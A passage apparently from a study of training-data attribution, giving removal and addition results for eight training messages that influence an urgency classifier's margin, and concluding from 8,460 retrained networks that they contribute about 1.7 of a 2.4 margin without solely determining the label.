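| Removal | The margin falls from 2.4 to 0.7, close to the predicted loss of 1.6; no random set changes it by more than 0.15 | The eight matter, but not enough to change the label |
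| Training with a background of 1,250 messages | The margin is 1.5 with the eight and −0.1 with eight random urgent messages | The eight are sufficient with this background |

The checks used 8,460 networks, more than twice as many as the selection. They support the claim that these eight messages provide about 1.7 of the margin of 2.4. However, the classifier would still mark the message as urgent without these eight, so the checks do not support the claim that it did so only because of them.
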